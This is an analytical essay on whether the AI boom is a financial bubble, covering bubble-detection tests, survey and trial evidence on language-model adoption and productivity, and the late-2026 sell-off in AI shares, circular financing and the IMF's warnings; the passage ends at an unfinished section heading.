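Some investors think nearly all bubbles burst. Jeremy Grantham's firm GMO calls an asset a bubble when its inflation-adjusted price is two standard deviations above its long-term trend. A normally distributed price would be further above trend than that only about 2% of the time. In *Valuing AI*, Grantham (2026) reports that GMO studied more than 300 such cases and found only a few genuine exceptions, including oil after 1970 and the Indian stock market. He expects US shares to return to trend "sooner or later".

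This rule makes it hard for any bubble to count as one that never burst, because it sets no deadline. A price that stays high for decades is just a bubble that hasn't burst yet. If analysts draw the trend through a price's whole history, including the years after the peak, a price that later fell will stand far above the line, while one that kept climbing will pull the line up and may never qualify as a bubble. GMO also has a commercial interest in the result, since it manages money on the principle that prices return to trend.

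### Testing prices for explosive growth

Many economists use a test by Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu, usually called PSY, to judge whether a boom still in progress is a bubble. Counting crashes can't show this. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, for example, runs PSY on house prices around the world.

The test relies on a property of rational bubbles, which have to keep growing at the rate of return that investors demand. A price without a bubble should wander unpredictably, in what statisticians call a random walk. Economists work with the logarithm of the price, y, so that equal percentage changes count equally, and estimate

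change in y this month = α + β × last month's y + noise

In a random walk, β is zero, because the level of the price does not help predict its next move. If β is negative, high prices tend to fall back. If β is positive, the price is explosive: the higher it goes, the faster it rises. With β at 0.05 and α at zero, a price about 10% above its starting point should rise by roughly another 0.5% in the next month, and a price 20% above it by roughly 1%.

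A bubble may last only a few months in a series that covers decades, so the test looks at many stretches of time:

1. Choose a month and estimate β over every stretch of data that ends in it, as long as the stretch exceeds a minimum length.
2. For each stretch, divide β by its margin of error, and keep the largest result.
3. Simulate thousands of random walks and find the value that this largest result exceeds only 5% of the time by chance.
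4. If the real result is above that value, date the start of a bubble to that month. The bubble ends when the result falls back below it.

Chen and colleagues object to the assumption that a price without a bubble follows a random walk. Suppose everyone knows that a new technology will make dividends grow slightly faster next year, much faster for several years, and then at the normal rate again once everyone uses it. Share prices will rise ahead of dividends as the fast years approach, and the rise will speed up. Once the fast years have passed, prices will fall relative to dividends. The ratio of price to dividends will rise and fall as it would in a bubble, even though the price equals fundamental value throughout.

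They simulated markets of this kind, using data on US shares since the Second World War. A test that works should give a false alarm in 5% of them. PSY gave one in 93% when they applied it to prices with a straight-line trend removed, and in 100% when they applied it to the ratio of price to dividends. When they subtracted the effect of the technology, which they knew exactly because they had built it into the simulations, false alarms fell to the expected rate. The size of the error depends on how strong the technology's effect is, and their basic model assumes that investors can foresee the whole course of that effect. Even so, the simulations show that an alarm from PSY during a technology boom isn't good evidence of a bubble.

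### The dot-com and AI booms, with technology removed

Nobody knows how much the technology affected real prices, so Chen and colleagues had to estimate it. They used three measures of technological progress: productivity, investment in information technology, and the number of patents granted. For the dot-com boom, they worked out how these measures related to the Nasdaq between 1975 and 1990, when they assumed there was no bubble. They used that relationship to predict the Nasdaq in later years, subtracted the prediction from the actual index, and ran PSY on the difference.

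The ordinary test had found explosive prices in May 1996 and from November 1999 to March 2000. After the adjustment, the 1996 signal disappeared and the main one ran from December 1999 to March 2000. This suggests that technology can account for much of the rise in the late 1990s but not for its last few months. The evidence is fairly weak, because the adjusted result passes only a 10% threshold for false alarms and disappears if the baseline period ends in 1988 or 1992 instead of 1990.

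For the AI boom, the analysis used 2006 to 2019 as the baseline and covered 2020 to 2025. The adjusted test gave no significant result with that baseline or any of 121 others. On average, the Nasdaq was about 17% below the level predicted from the technology measures. When economic and financial measures were added, for a total of nine, the result was significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level.

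Neither the ordinary PSY test nor the adjusted one found explosive prices in the Nasdaq between 2020 and 2025. The adjustment therefore had no false signal to remove, which makes the result weaker reassurance about AI than it first appears. The adjustment made more difference for individual companies. The ordinary test found explosive prices for Microsoft, Alphabet, Tesla and Nvidia. When the test was adjusted for each company's sales and research spending, the signals for Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia disappeared, Tesla's remained, and a new one appeared for Apple.

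Chen and colleagues also warn that a boom can raise the measures they use to explain it. High share prices help companies pay for computers and research, which then look like evidence of progress. If a bubble had added 40% to prices and three-quarters of its effect also showed up in the technology measures, the adjusted data would show a bubble of only about 10%. A signal that remains after the adjustment is therefore more convincing, but the lack of one doesn't prove there was no speculation.

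The problem is especially serious for AI because investment in information technology has a large effect on the predicted price. In the estimates for 2006 to 2019, a 1% increase in that investment is associated with a 2.1% higher Nasdaq. If companies raise the investment by 20% and nothing else changes, the predicted index rises by 48%. By this method, the higher share prices then count as justified, whether or not anyone ever uses the new equipment profitably. The same error would have occurred in 1847, when railway spending peaked and many of the lines would never make a profit. The data end in December 2025, so the results don't cover share prices in 2026.

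### Looking for a signal in scientific papers

Because prices are hard to interpret, Aksheytha Chelikavada and Casey Bennett looked for an earlier warning in the research that leads to new technologies. *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles* (2025) compares 1994–2001 with 2017–2024. For each period, Chelikavada and Bennett started from influential papers, such as the 1994 paper on the World Wide Web and the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They collected papers that cited these, then papers that cited those, and mapped which scientists cited one another. They then used several forecasting models to test whether the patterns from the dot-com years, combined with data on share prices and new listings, carried over to AI.

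The patterns mostly did not carry over, although some AI researchers' influence spread in much the same way as that of researchers in the 1990s. Chelikavada and Bennett conclude that AI is either a new kind of bubble or not a bubble at all, which leaves the question open. They could collect at most 200 citing papers for each paper. They argue that this limit hardly matters because few papers receive even 100 citations, but they deliberately started from some of the most cited papers in the field, for which it excludes nearly all the data. They also had data from only one earlier bubble, so their model can't separate the features that crashes share from those specific to the 1990s.

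## Surveys and trials: how much large language models are used and what they achieve

Share prices and citation patterns are indirect evidence about a technology. Surveys of how often people use it, and trials comparing their work with and without it, are more direct. Economists have run many of both on large language models since 2023. More than a billion people use the models, while most companies report no effect on profit. These results conflict much less than they seem to, because what the models can do, how much people use them, and what anyone earns as a result are separate questions.

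### What the models can do

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text. Its developers then train it to follow instructions and solve problems. Many models now also work as agents, searching for information, running software and checking results over many steps.

To measure progress, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates how long skilled people need for software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to the blogger Dubach, Claude Opus 4.6, from the AI company Anthropic, reached about 12 hours (719 minutes) in February 2026, and the task length has doubled about every 128 days since 2023. By the end of 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

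Models have also helped to solve famous open problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had worked out with Claude. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The same month, a start-up used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026).

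Models do well at proofs and software partly because a computer can easily check the results. No program can confirm that a contract protects a client or that a marketing plan will work, so an expert has to read the model's draft, which uses up some of the time saved. METR's software tasks are also tidier than most real work, and Dubach notes that progress on messier tasks may be slower. These achievements therefore show what the models can do at their best, but not how useful they will be in an ordinary office.

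### How many people use them

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives the company's latest user count, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (PPC Land, 2026) gives Google's. The main sources on American workers are Gallup's page of regular poll results, *Artificial Intelligence*, and a quarterly survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Fortune reported the Census Bureau's figure for businesses in December 2026, and McKinsey (2026) asked companies about profit for *The state of AI in 2026*.

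| Source | Population | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People worldwide | Using its products in a given week | 1.2 billion |
| Google, October 2026 | People worldwide | Using the Gemini app in a given month | More than 1 billion |
| Gallup, August 2026 | US employees | Using AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | US employees | Using it at least a few times a week | 32% |
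| Gallup, August 2026 | US employees | Using it daily | 16% |
| Bick and colleagues, spring 2026 | Employed Americans aged 18–64 | Using generative AI for work | 45% |
| Census Bureau, late 2026 | US businesses | Using AI in any business function | About 25% |
| McKinsey, 2026 | Companies in its survey | Reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% |

The last two rows describe different companies, which is why more companies appear to profit from AI than use it. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. McKinsey's survey includes many large companies, and 88% of its respondents in 2025 worked for organisations that used AI.

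Surveys of AI use can produce very different figures that are all correct, because they count different things. In a hypothetical town with nine shops of 10 workers each and one company of 910, only the company uses AI. The rate of use is then 10% of firms, or 91% if firms are weighted by number of workers. If 300 of the company's workers use AI themselves, the rate among workers is 30%.

Three surveys of AI use in the United States in 2025 produced very different figures. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI, Bick and colleagues found that 41% of workers did, and a survey of executives implied that 78% of the workforce had an employer that used it. Allen (2026), who compared the surveys for the Federal Reserve in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, thinks that differences in sampling and weighting explain most of the gaps.

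Weighting firms by their number of employees explains only part of the 60-point gap between the Census Bureau's figure for AI use and the executives' figure. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* applies this weighting to the Bureau's own data and gets 32%, which closes 14 points of the gap. Some of the rest may come from executives who count a small trial in one department as use, and Allen suggests that executives now feel pressure to report using AI. Even among the firms that the Census Bureau counts as users, 57% use AI in three business functions or fewer.

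The wording of survey questions also affects how much AI use is reported. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", so a bakery that used ChatGPT only for its advertisements could correctly answer no. The bureau then asked about use in any business function, and the share of manufacturers that reported using AI more than doubled. A chart that joins the two series would show a surge caused mostly by the change in wording.

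The growth since then is better evidence because the question has stayed the same. The share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and about a quarter by the end of the year.

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months, and TechInformed describes a government working paper that compared their answers with later use. In the third quarter of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025, firms no longer overestimated their use. Just over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were.

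The companies' own user counts also need careful reading. Adding OpenAI's users to Google's would count many people twice, and a weekly count includes both people who asked for one recipe and people who worked with the model all week. User numbers can also grow very fast and still miss a company's target. The Information reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT was close to 1 billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI had aimed to reach that number.

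Small changes in any of these figures mean little. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports another study involving Gallup, in which 28% of employees used AI at least weekly. That is lower than the 32% in Gallup's regular poll, even though "at least weekly" is the looser definition. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that one recent survey found use of AI at work falling, while two others found it rising.

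### Faster than the personal computer

For the first survey in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) asked people whether they used generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video, for their job. They adapted the question from one about computers in a 1984 government survey. In 2024, about two years after ChatGPT's release, 27% of workers used generative AI for their job, compared with 25% who used a computer in 1984, three years after IBM released its personal computer.

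Including home use makes the difference larger. The same economists, writing for the St. Louis Fed (2024), found that 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024. The internet took about five years to reach that level after it opened to commercial traffic in April 1995, and personal computers took about 12 years.

Adoption has since risen further. By May 2026, 62% of people used generative AI at work or at home, according to the Stanford lab, while personal computers took 20 years to reach 66%. These estimates are not exact. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* puts overall use in late 2024 at 45%, compared with 39% in the working paper, but a six-point revision is too small to erase generative AI's lead of several years over personal computers.

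Generative AI spread faster than the internet even if we count from 2020, when OpenAI first let outside developers use its GPT-3 model. From then, it took about four years to reach 39%. The choice of starting dates, which is the most obvious objection to the comparison, therefore doesn't explain the difference.

The comparison shows less about how much people value AI, because the cheapest IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. People who paid nothing can also stop using it without losing anything. But a low price isn't enough to attract users. Creating a blockchain address is also free, and few companies were using blockchain ten years after Bitcoin started.

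### How much of the working day

Most people who use AI at work use it for much less of the day than an office worker in 1984, who might have sat at a computer all day. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports survey results showing that generative AI accounted for 6.3% of all US work hours in May 2026 and saved time equal to 2.2% of those hours.

These figures cover all workers, including the 55% who didn't use AI for work and so saved nothing. If users worked average hours, they saved about 4.9% of their time, or two hours in a 40-hour week. Each hour with AI saved roughly 20 minutes. The overall saving was 1.4% in late 2024, so it grew by more than half in about 18 months.

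The savings are users' estimates of how much longer their work would have taken without AI, which is hard to judge. Workers also describe fairly modest changes. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in collaboration or mental effort. In Gallup's May 2026 poll of employees whose organisations had introduced AI, 65% thought it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked.

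Saving time does not always lead to more output or higher pay. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked survey answers from about 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, but the records showed no measurable change in their earnings or hours. The records ended in 2024, so the study does not measure the effects of agents.

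### What trials found

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't would be misleading, because the two groups differ in other ways. Jones (2026) found in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that users were more likely to have good jobs already. Trials avoid this problem because researchers choose who gets the tool, or access depends on an employer's timetable.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) examines a software company that gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant in stages. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. The study compared agents who had the assistant with similar agents who did not have it yet.

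Other researchers randomly assigned who could use AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks such as press releases. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested consultants on tasks that suited the model and on a business problem chosen so that the model would tend to get it wrong. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2024), Cui and colleagues analysed trials of a code-completion tool at three companies.

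| Study | Model | Workers | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | GPT-3 generation, from about 2020 | 5,172 support agents | 15% more problems solved per hour |
| Noy and Zhang | First version of ChatGPT | 453 professionals | 40% less time and 18% higher quality |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 | 758 consultants | 25% faster on suitable tasks, but 19 points less likely to solve the misleading problem |
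| Cui and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, 2022–23 | 4,867 programmers | 26% more finished tasks |

The customer-support result is the most useful for judging ordinary work, because it comes from thousands of people doing their real jobs for months. New and less skilled agents gained most, probably because the assistant was trained on the best agents' chats and passed their methods on. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. Agents kept some of the gain even when the system was down, so they had learned something from using it.

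Later experiments reached different results about who benefits. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Gálvez and Lombardi (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve with or without an AI assistant. Everyone did better with AI, and less educated people gained most. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had people teach themselves a technical subject and found that the gains depended on how well they could question the model and check its answers. Those who were bad at this gained little or did worse. Both results can be true, because weaker workers gain from good answers but are also less likely to notice bad ones.

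### The programmers who were slower

In 2025 METR published the trial that sceptics cite most often. It recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers usually used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

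The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%, and it applies to people who already knew their code so well that they needed little help. The gap between what they believed and what was measured matters more, because it casts doubt on every survey that asks people how much time AI saves them.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By then many of them used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can write and test code for long periods without help. METR (2026) reports that with AI, tasks took the original group 18% less time, with a range from 38% less to 9% more, and the new group 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference to how long either group took.

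Both estimates are probably too low, because the programmers kept some of their best uses of AI out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI cuts the time for two of them by 80% and does nothing for the rest. AI saves 16% of the time overall, but if the programmer holds back those two tasks, the trial will show no saving. Some programmers refused to take part for similar reasons, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged them too.

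*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall, and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that programmers can partly predict where AI will help, even if they overestimate how much.

They may still be exaggerating. In a separate survey, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work.

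So the 2025 result is a poor guide to programmers in late 2026, who use much stronger models in a different way. But METR has no reliable number to replace it, because of the refusals and withheld tasks. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials with fixed tasks, which participants couldn't withhold.

### From faster work to profit

A company that speeds up its staff doesn't always earn more. A support centre that answers 15% more questions per worker can employ fewer people, reply sooner or charge less. If its competitors buy the same tool, competition will probably push prices down until customers get most of the benefit, much as railway passengers and internet users did.

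This may be one reason only 37% of the companies in McKinsey's 2026 survey reported any effect on operating profit, almost the same share as the year before. In the 2025 survey, most companies that reported an effect put it at less than 5% of their operating profit. These are respondents' estimates, and McKinsey sells advice on using AI.

A much gloomier figure became famous in August 2025, when news outlets reported an MIT finding that 95% of companies' AI projects had failed. It came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally and colleagues at Project NANDA, an MIT group. They interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects. They then estimated how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool:

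| Tool | Investigated it | Ran a pilot | Implemented it successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% covers every organisation outside the bottom right-hand cell, including the 80% that had never piloted a task-specific tool and so had no project that could fail. Of the 20% that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded. For general chatbots, four out of five pilots succeeded, which few news reports mentioned.

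The definition of success was also unusual. A task-specific tool counted as successful only if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and the researchers looked for returns six months after the pilot. A tool that saved everyone an hour a week could easily count as a failure. Because nobody checked the accounts, an executive's favourable remark could be enough for a tool to count as a success.

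The sample was also small. If the 5% came from the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them. Challapally and colleagues called their figures only "directionally accurate". Project NANDA also develops technology for connecting AI agents, and the report recommended agents that learn and remember as the way to succeed.

The claim that few custom projects had raised profits by mid-2025 is still plausible, and McKinsey's surveys are consistent with it. The number spread much as the claim about 90% of blockchain projects had, because people could easily repeat it without saying what it was a percentage of. A less famous result helps explain why surveys of workers find more use than surveys of firms. Only 40% of companies had bought a chatbot subscription, but workers at more than 90% of companies regularly used their own accounts.

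### Factories and electric motors

Optimists reply that large gains from a general-purpose technology always take time. Their favourite example comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), in which the economic historian Paul David asked why computers had not yet raised productivity much and compared them with electric power.

Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply half until about 1920. Manufacturing productivity growth rose to more than 5% a year in the 1920s. David calculated that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration.

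The design of factory buildings caused the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Machines had to stand near a shaft, so owners built compact factories several storeys high. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

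The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required a new factory, and few owners would tear down an old one that still made money. Engineers and managers also had to learn how to design the new factories.

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that when companies adopt a new technology, their productivity appears to fall before it rises, in the shape of a J. The companies spend money on training staff and reorganising work. Official statistics count the hours this takes but mostly ignore the value of what it creates.

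For example, a company has 100 workers who produce $10 million of goods a year. In the first year, ten of them redesign the company's work around AI, and output falls to $9 million. Measured productivity falls by 10%, even if the redesign is worth the $1 million of lost output. Two years later, all 100 are back at their usual jobs and produce $11 million. Productivity appears to have risen by 22%, but it is only 10% higher than before the redesign.

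In David's account, productivity took off when electric motors supplied about half of factory power. The share of work hours that involve AI seems a better comparison with that figure than the share of workers who use it, since an old factory with one electric light would not have counted as electrified. AI accounts for only 6.3% of work hours, which is closer to electric motors' share of factory power in 1899. Judged instead by the 45% of workers who use generative AI, the gains should arrive soon.

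Some gains may already be visible. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that European industries that used more AI had faster productivity growth after 2019, but not between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI existed. In the United States, an industry where the share of workers using AI was 10 percentage points higher had about 2.9 percentage points more productivity growth from 2022 to 2025.

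That extra growth seems too large for AI alone to have caused. In the same study, 43% of American workers used AI and the time savings came to 2.3% of all work, so ten more users per hundred workers should save only about 0.5%. The rest of the extra growth probably has other causes, such as good management, which could make an industry both grow faster and adopt AI sooner. Bick and colleagues do not claim the link is causal.

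### What would count against the J-curve

The J-curve can excuse any disappointment, because supporters of a technology that has achieved nothing can always say that it is still at the bottom of the curve. David also chose electricity as his example knowing that it had succeeded. Wang and Chen warn that investors may already be paying for gains that companies have yet to earn.

Researchers can check some of the theory's claims before the economy as a whole improves. If companies are at the bottom of the J-curve, they must be spending a lot of time reorganising and training. In August 2026 only 26% of employees told Gallup that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI. A company that has bought subscriptions and changed nothing else isn't making the hidden investment the theory describes, so the theory can't explain its poor results.

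Companies that reorganised should also pull ahead of similar companies that didn't. An observer in 1905 could have compared the few factories designed around electric motors with older ones, without waiting for the 1920s. The Census Bureau could make a similar comparison by linking firms' answers about AI to their later sales and payrolls.

Such a test needs a deadline set in advance. Five years would be generous, since changing how an office works is quicker than rebuilding a factory. If companies that reorganised around AI by 2026 produce no more per worker in 2031 than similar companies that didn't, the J-curve will have failed as a defence of AI. It will also fail if companies stop using the tools before then, because the later gains depend on continued use.

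Blockchain's supporters could have asked for the same patience in 2019, when five of the six largest shipping lines had agreed to join TradeLens. The platform closed less than four years later because it could not cover its costs.

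## Prices, spending and revenue in the AI boom

In the autumn of 2026 investors began to doubt that AI could cover its own, far larger costs. Nvidia's shares lost nearly half their value in just over six weeks, then recovered part of the loss. Company results, bond sales and share prices show what the boom costs, who is earning money from it and what investors expect. They are much less useful for predicting how many people will use AI in ten years.

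### Who is spending and who is earning

AI-related capital spending will reach about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031, according to a Goldman Sachs model that Wang and Chen cite. Much of the money comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Four of them (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft) spent nearly $300 billion on capital projects of all kinds in 2025.

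Nvidia collects a large part of this spending. Its revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2026 was $81.6 billion, 92% of it from data centres. In November it reported more demand for its chips than it could easily meet and raised its revenue forecast for 2027.

The companies that build the models earn much less. OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target for the fourth quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). In the third quarter, OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in November.

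These revenues can't simply be added together, because when OpenAI pays a cloud company for computing and the cloud company buys chips from Nvidia, the same dollar may appear in three sets of accounts. In the long run, only money from people and firms that use AI can pay for the whole system.

### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic's public offering gave a leading model company a daily market price for the first time. On 19 November 2026 the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest offering on record. It was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press. Its private valuation in January had been $350 billion.

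The share price then swung sharply. Bomey reported in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026) that it touched $115.10 on the first day and closed at $88.91 on the second. That close was 23% below the high, and by the fourth day the price was below $83. By 4 December, some two weeks after trading began, it was about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune. That put it at roughly $120, above the first-day high.

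Only about 5% of the company was on sale, so a small group of optimists may have set the price, as in Miller's theory. A better test will come once earlier shareholders can sell too and many more shares reach the market.

### The fall and the partial recovery

Nvidia's shares reached their record high on 6 October 2026. The Nasdaq and the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, reached theirs the same month.

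| Date | What the figures measure | Nvidia | Nasdaq | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | Change on the day | – | −5.5% | −4.4% |
| 20 November | Change since 6 October | −47.5% | −17.9% | −11.6% |
| 1 December | Distance below the record | 34% | – | 5.3% |
| 4 December | Change on the day | −7.8% | −2.4% | −1.5% |

By its low on 20 November, Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion of market value. By 1 December its shares had risen about a quarter from that low but were still a third below their record. AI shares then fell again. On 4 December the Nasdaq closed at 24,187 and the S&P 500 at 7,297.

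Greenwood and colleagues defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% across a whole industry. Nvidia's shares fell that much, but Nvidia is only one company, and the Nasdaq fell less than half as far. In the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq lost 78%.

### Sorting out the causes

News reports attributed the sell-off to at least four causes: interest rates, politics, a scandal at Nvidia and doubts about AI spending. These causes overlapped in November, but the doubts about spending came first.

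In the last week of October, Alphabet reported slower growth in search advertising, partly because of its own AI answers, and its shares fell 13%, their worst day on record. Amazon reported a plunge in free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure. Intel's shares fell 29% in a day after it forecast weak sales of personal computers, whose makers were struggling with memory prices that the AI boom had driven up. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) notes that October was the Nasdaq's worst month in more than a year. These events preceded the midterm elections and the Nvidia scandal.

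The elections on 3 November added a political risk, as voters backed halts to data-centre construction and Democratic victories made further restrictions more likely. But the timing of the sell-off is hard to explain by the vote alone. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reports that US shares had their best day in three months on 4 November, the day after the election, and fell 4.4% on 5 November.

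Nvidia's revenue rose from $27.0 billion in fiscal 2023 to $130.5 billion in fiscal 2025, mainly because technology companies bought its chips to train and run AI models. Its share price also rose sharply but remained sensitive to doubts about future spending. On 27 January 2025 the shares fell 17%, while the Nasdaq Composite fell about 3%. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that it said took far less computing power to train than comparable American models, and investors worried that demand for Nvidia's chips would weaken.

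Higher interest rates can hurt AI shares by making data centres more expensive to finance and by reducing the present value of distant profits. In early December the US government was paying about 5% to borrow for ten years, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise short-term rates again.

On two days in December, AI shares moved in the opposite direction to the one interest rates would suggest, which helps separate the effect of rates from other influences. On 1 December the ten-year rate rose from 4.93% to 5.05%. Shares in housebuilders fell, as they usually do when mortgages become more expensive, but Nvidia and other chipmakers rose, according to AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). On 4 December the rate fell after weak employment figures. AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reports that housebuilders and most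 other shares outside technology rose that day, while AI shares fell.

Nvidia had bad news of its own on 4 December, a report that it would file its quarterly accounts late. But Oracle's shares also fell to their lowest level in more than three years, and The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) links the fall in other AI shares to the news that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets. Two days are too few to show how much each cause contributed over two months, especially since high borrowing costs may take effect gradually, but they suggest that investors had doubts about AI's revenue that lower interest rates would not remove.

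### A circular deal, traced

Some of those doubts concern circular financing, because it makes it hard to tell how much of the revenue comes from outside the industry. Edward Chancellor, a historian of bubbles, describes the best-known case in the second half of Grantham's essay for the investment firm GMO. As it stood in January 2026, the money was supposed to travel like this:

1. Nvidia, which already owned shares in OpenAI, had committed another $100 billion to it in 2025.
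2. OpenAI pays Microsoft, which owns 27% of OpenAI, to run its models in Microsoft's data centres.
3. Microsoft buys Nvidia chips for those data centres.
4. Nvidia records the sale as revenue, and the higher revenue supports its share price.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nvidia invests $10 billion in OpenAI and all of it comes back as orders for chips that cost $3 billion to make. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit. Its cash has fallen by $3 billion, and it holds OpenAI shares that it bought for $10 billion. If those shares keep their value, Nvidia is $7 billion better off. If they become worthless, Nvidia loses a customer and has to write off $10 billion, which turns the $7 billion profit into a $3 billion loss.

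Suppliers in many industries help their customers pay, and this is not deceptive if investors know the terms. Nvidia may also understand OpenAI's prospects better than a bank would. But the supplier's sales are then no longer independent evidence of demand. In the dot-com boom, the equipment makers Nortel and Lucent lent money to telecommunications companies and recorded the resulting sales, but later took losses when the borrowers defaulted.

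Investors often don't know the terms of AI deals. In a June report, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, criticised poor disclosure and warned that companies might pledge the same asset to several lenders, according to Quartz (2026).

### What the IMF found

In April 2026 the IMF thought circular financing had a modest effect on financial stability. By October, it ranked a fall in AI-related shares and debt among the three main risks to financial markets. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarises the IMF's October *Global Financial Stability Report*, which reviewed 14 circular deals since 2023. Companies that received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return.

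The $1.4 trillion of circular deals often described in headlines is the total of promised purchases, not money already paid. Even if the companies spent all $950 billion of their financing on their backers' products, they would need another $450 billion from customers or new investors to buy everything they have promised to.

The companies that received the investment owe about $320 billion of the debt, and a handful of them account for most of the financing and the promises, as Stan reported in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (2026). The IMF calls the result "wrong-way risk". If one of these companies struggles, its backers lose expected sales, as any supplier would, but their shares in it and loans to it also lose value.

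Hyperscalers are also borrowing more. They now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, compared with less than 1% in 2024. In the IMF's crash scenario, economic output, investment and consumption would all suffer by 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*. The scenario is a stress test, so it estimates the damage from a crash but not its likelihood.

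### How much revenue would pay for the chips

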